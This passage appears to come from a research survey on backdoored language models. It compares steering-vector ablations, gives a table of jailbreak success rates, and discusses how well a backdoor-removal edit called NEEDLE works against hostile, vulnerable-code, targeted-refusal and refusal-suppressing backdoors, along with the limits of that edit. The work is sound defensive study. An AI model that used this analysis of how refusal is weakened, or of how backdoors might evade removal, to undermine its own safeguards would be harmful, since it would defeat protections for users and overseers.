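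Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched for a better direction to remove. Their method learns one for each steering vector by jointly optimizing refusal of harmful prompts, the trait the vector should produce, and answers to harmless prompts. The table gives jailbreak success averaged over three traits and seven settings, one of which has no jailbreak.

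| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed from vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed from vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The learned direction did far better than the standard refusal direction and brought both Qwen models below their unsteered rates, so it must add some refusal as well as undo the damage. Removing two, four or eight learned directions gave no better overall trade-off than removing one. Learned directions for different traits had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84 with each other. Which part of refusal is at risk therefore depends partly on the vector, so a fixed subspace like NEEDLE's could miss it.

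*Steering Externalities* (2026) found that vectors meant for harmless purposes, following instructions and writing in JSON, also weakened refusal and made jailbreaks more successful. This supports the geometric explanation of why NEEDLE reduces safety, but it makes that reduction weaker evidence about backdoors. If a vector for writing in JSON interferes with refusal, an overlap between refusal and a backdoor direction does not imply that the backdoor works through refusal.

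### What this means for a defender who ablates refusal

The overlap between two directions is symmetric, but deleting one has very different effects from deleting the other. In Gemma's hostile model, ablating the refusal subspace would remove about 16% of the trigger's shift, yet in the single-layer test it left the model refusing only 18.0% of the requests it had previously refused. Deleting the backdoor direction cut insults to 5.5% but raised harmful responses by 14 points. A defender who ablates refusal to stop a hostile or vulnerable-code backdoor would lose most of the model's refusals for a small reduction in the shift.

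Ablating refusal makes more sense against a targeted-refusal backdoor. In Qwen, it would remove about 74% of the shift at an overlap of 0.86, but it would also remove safety refusals. Since the planted apology appears on harmless requests, the defender could ablate refusal only on prompts that a separate classifier judges harmless. Any harmful request the classifier missed would then reach a model with weakened refusal. Nobody has tested this defense on a backdoored model.

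Ablating refusal would worsen a backdoor that suppresses refusal, and NEEDLE might not remove it easily either. The backdoor direction would probably point almost directly against refusal, so little of it would lie outside the protected subspace. At an overlap of 0.95, the edit would be 3.2 times as large as one without protection. Holding the refusal coordinates fixed would also preserve the low values caused by the trigger, unless the correction step restored them to their untriggered values, as it does for targeted refusal. Kim and colleagues did not test this kind of backdoor.

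A defender must know the trigger to use NEEDLE, so its success depends on an earlier detection step. Kim and colleagues did not test whether a removed backdoor returns after further fine-tuning, or whether an attacker could design one to evade the edit. Since the standard edit starts at layer 12, anything the embedding layer or earlier layers write along the backdoor direction stays in the residual stream.

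A defender can, however, estimate the refusal subspace without the trigger. The defender could then remove the refusal component from a deception direction $\hat{r}$ and steer along $\hat{r} - RR^{\top}\hat{r}$ instead. This should reduce the risk that an attempt to suppress a backdoor also weakens refusal, but the results of Li and colleagues suggest that the protection would be partial. The learned directions of Li and Kasneci might protect refusal better, but the defender would have to replace the objective that preserves the steering effect, because measuring backdoor suppression requires triggered prompts.
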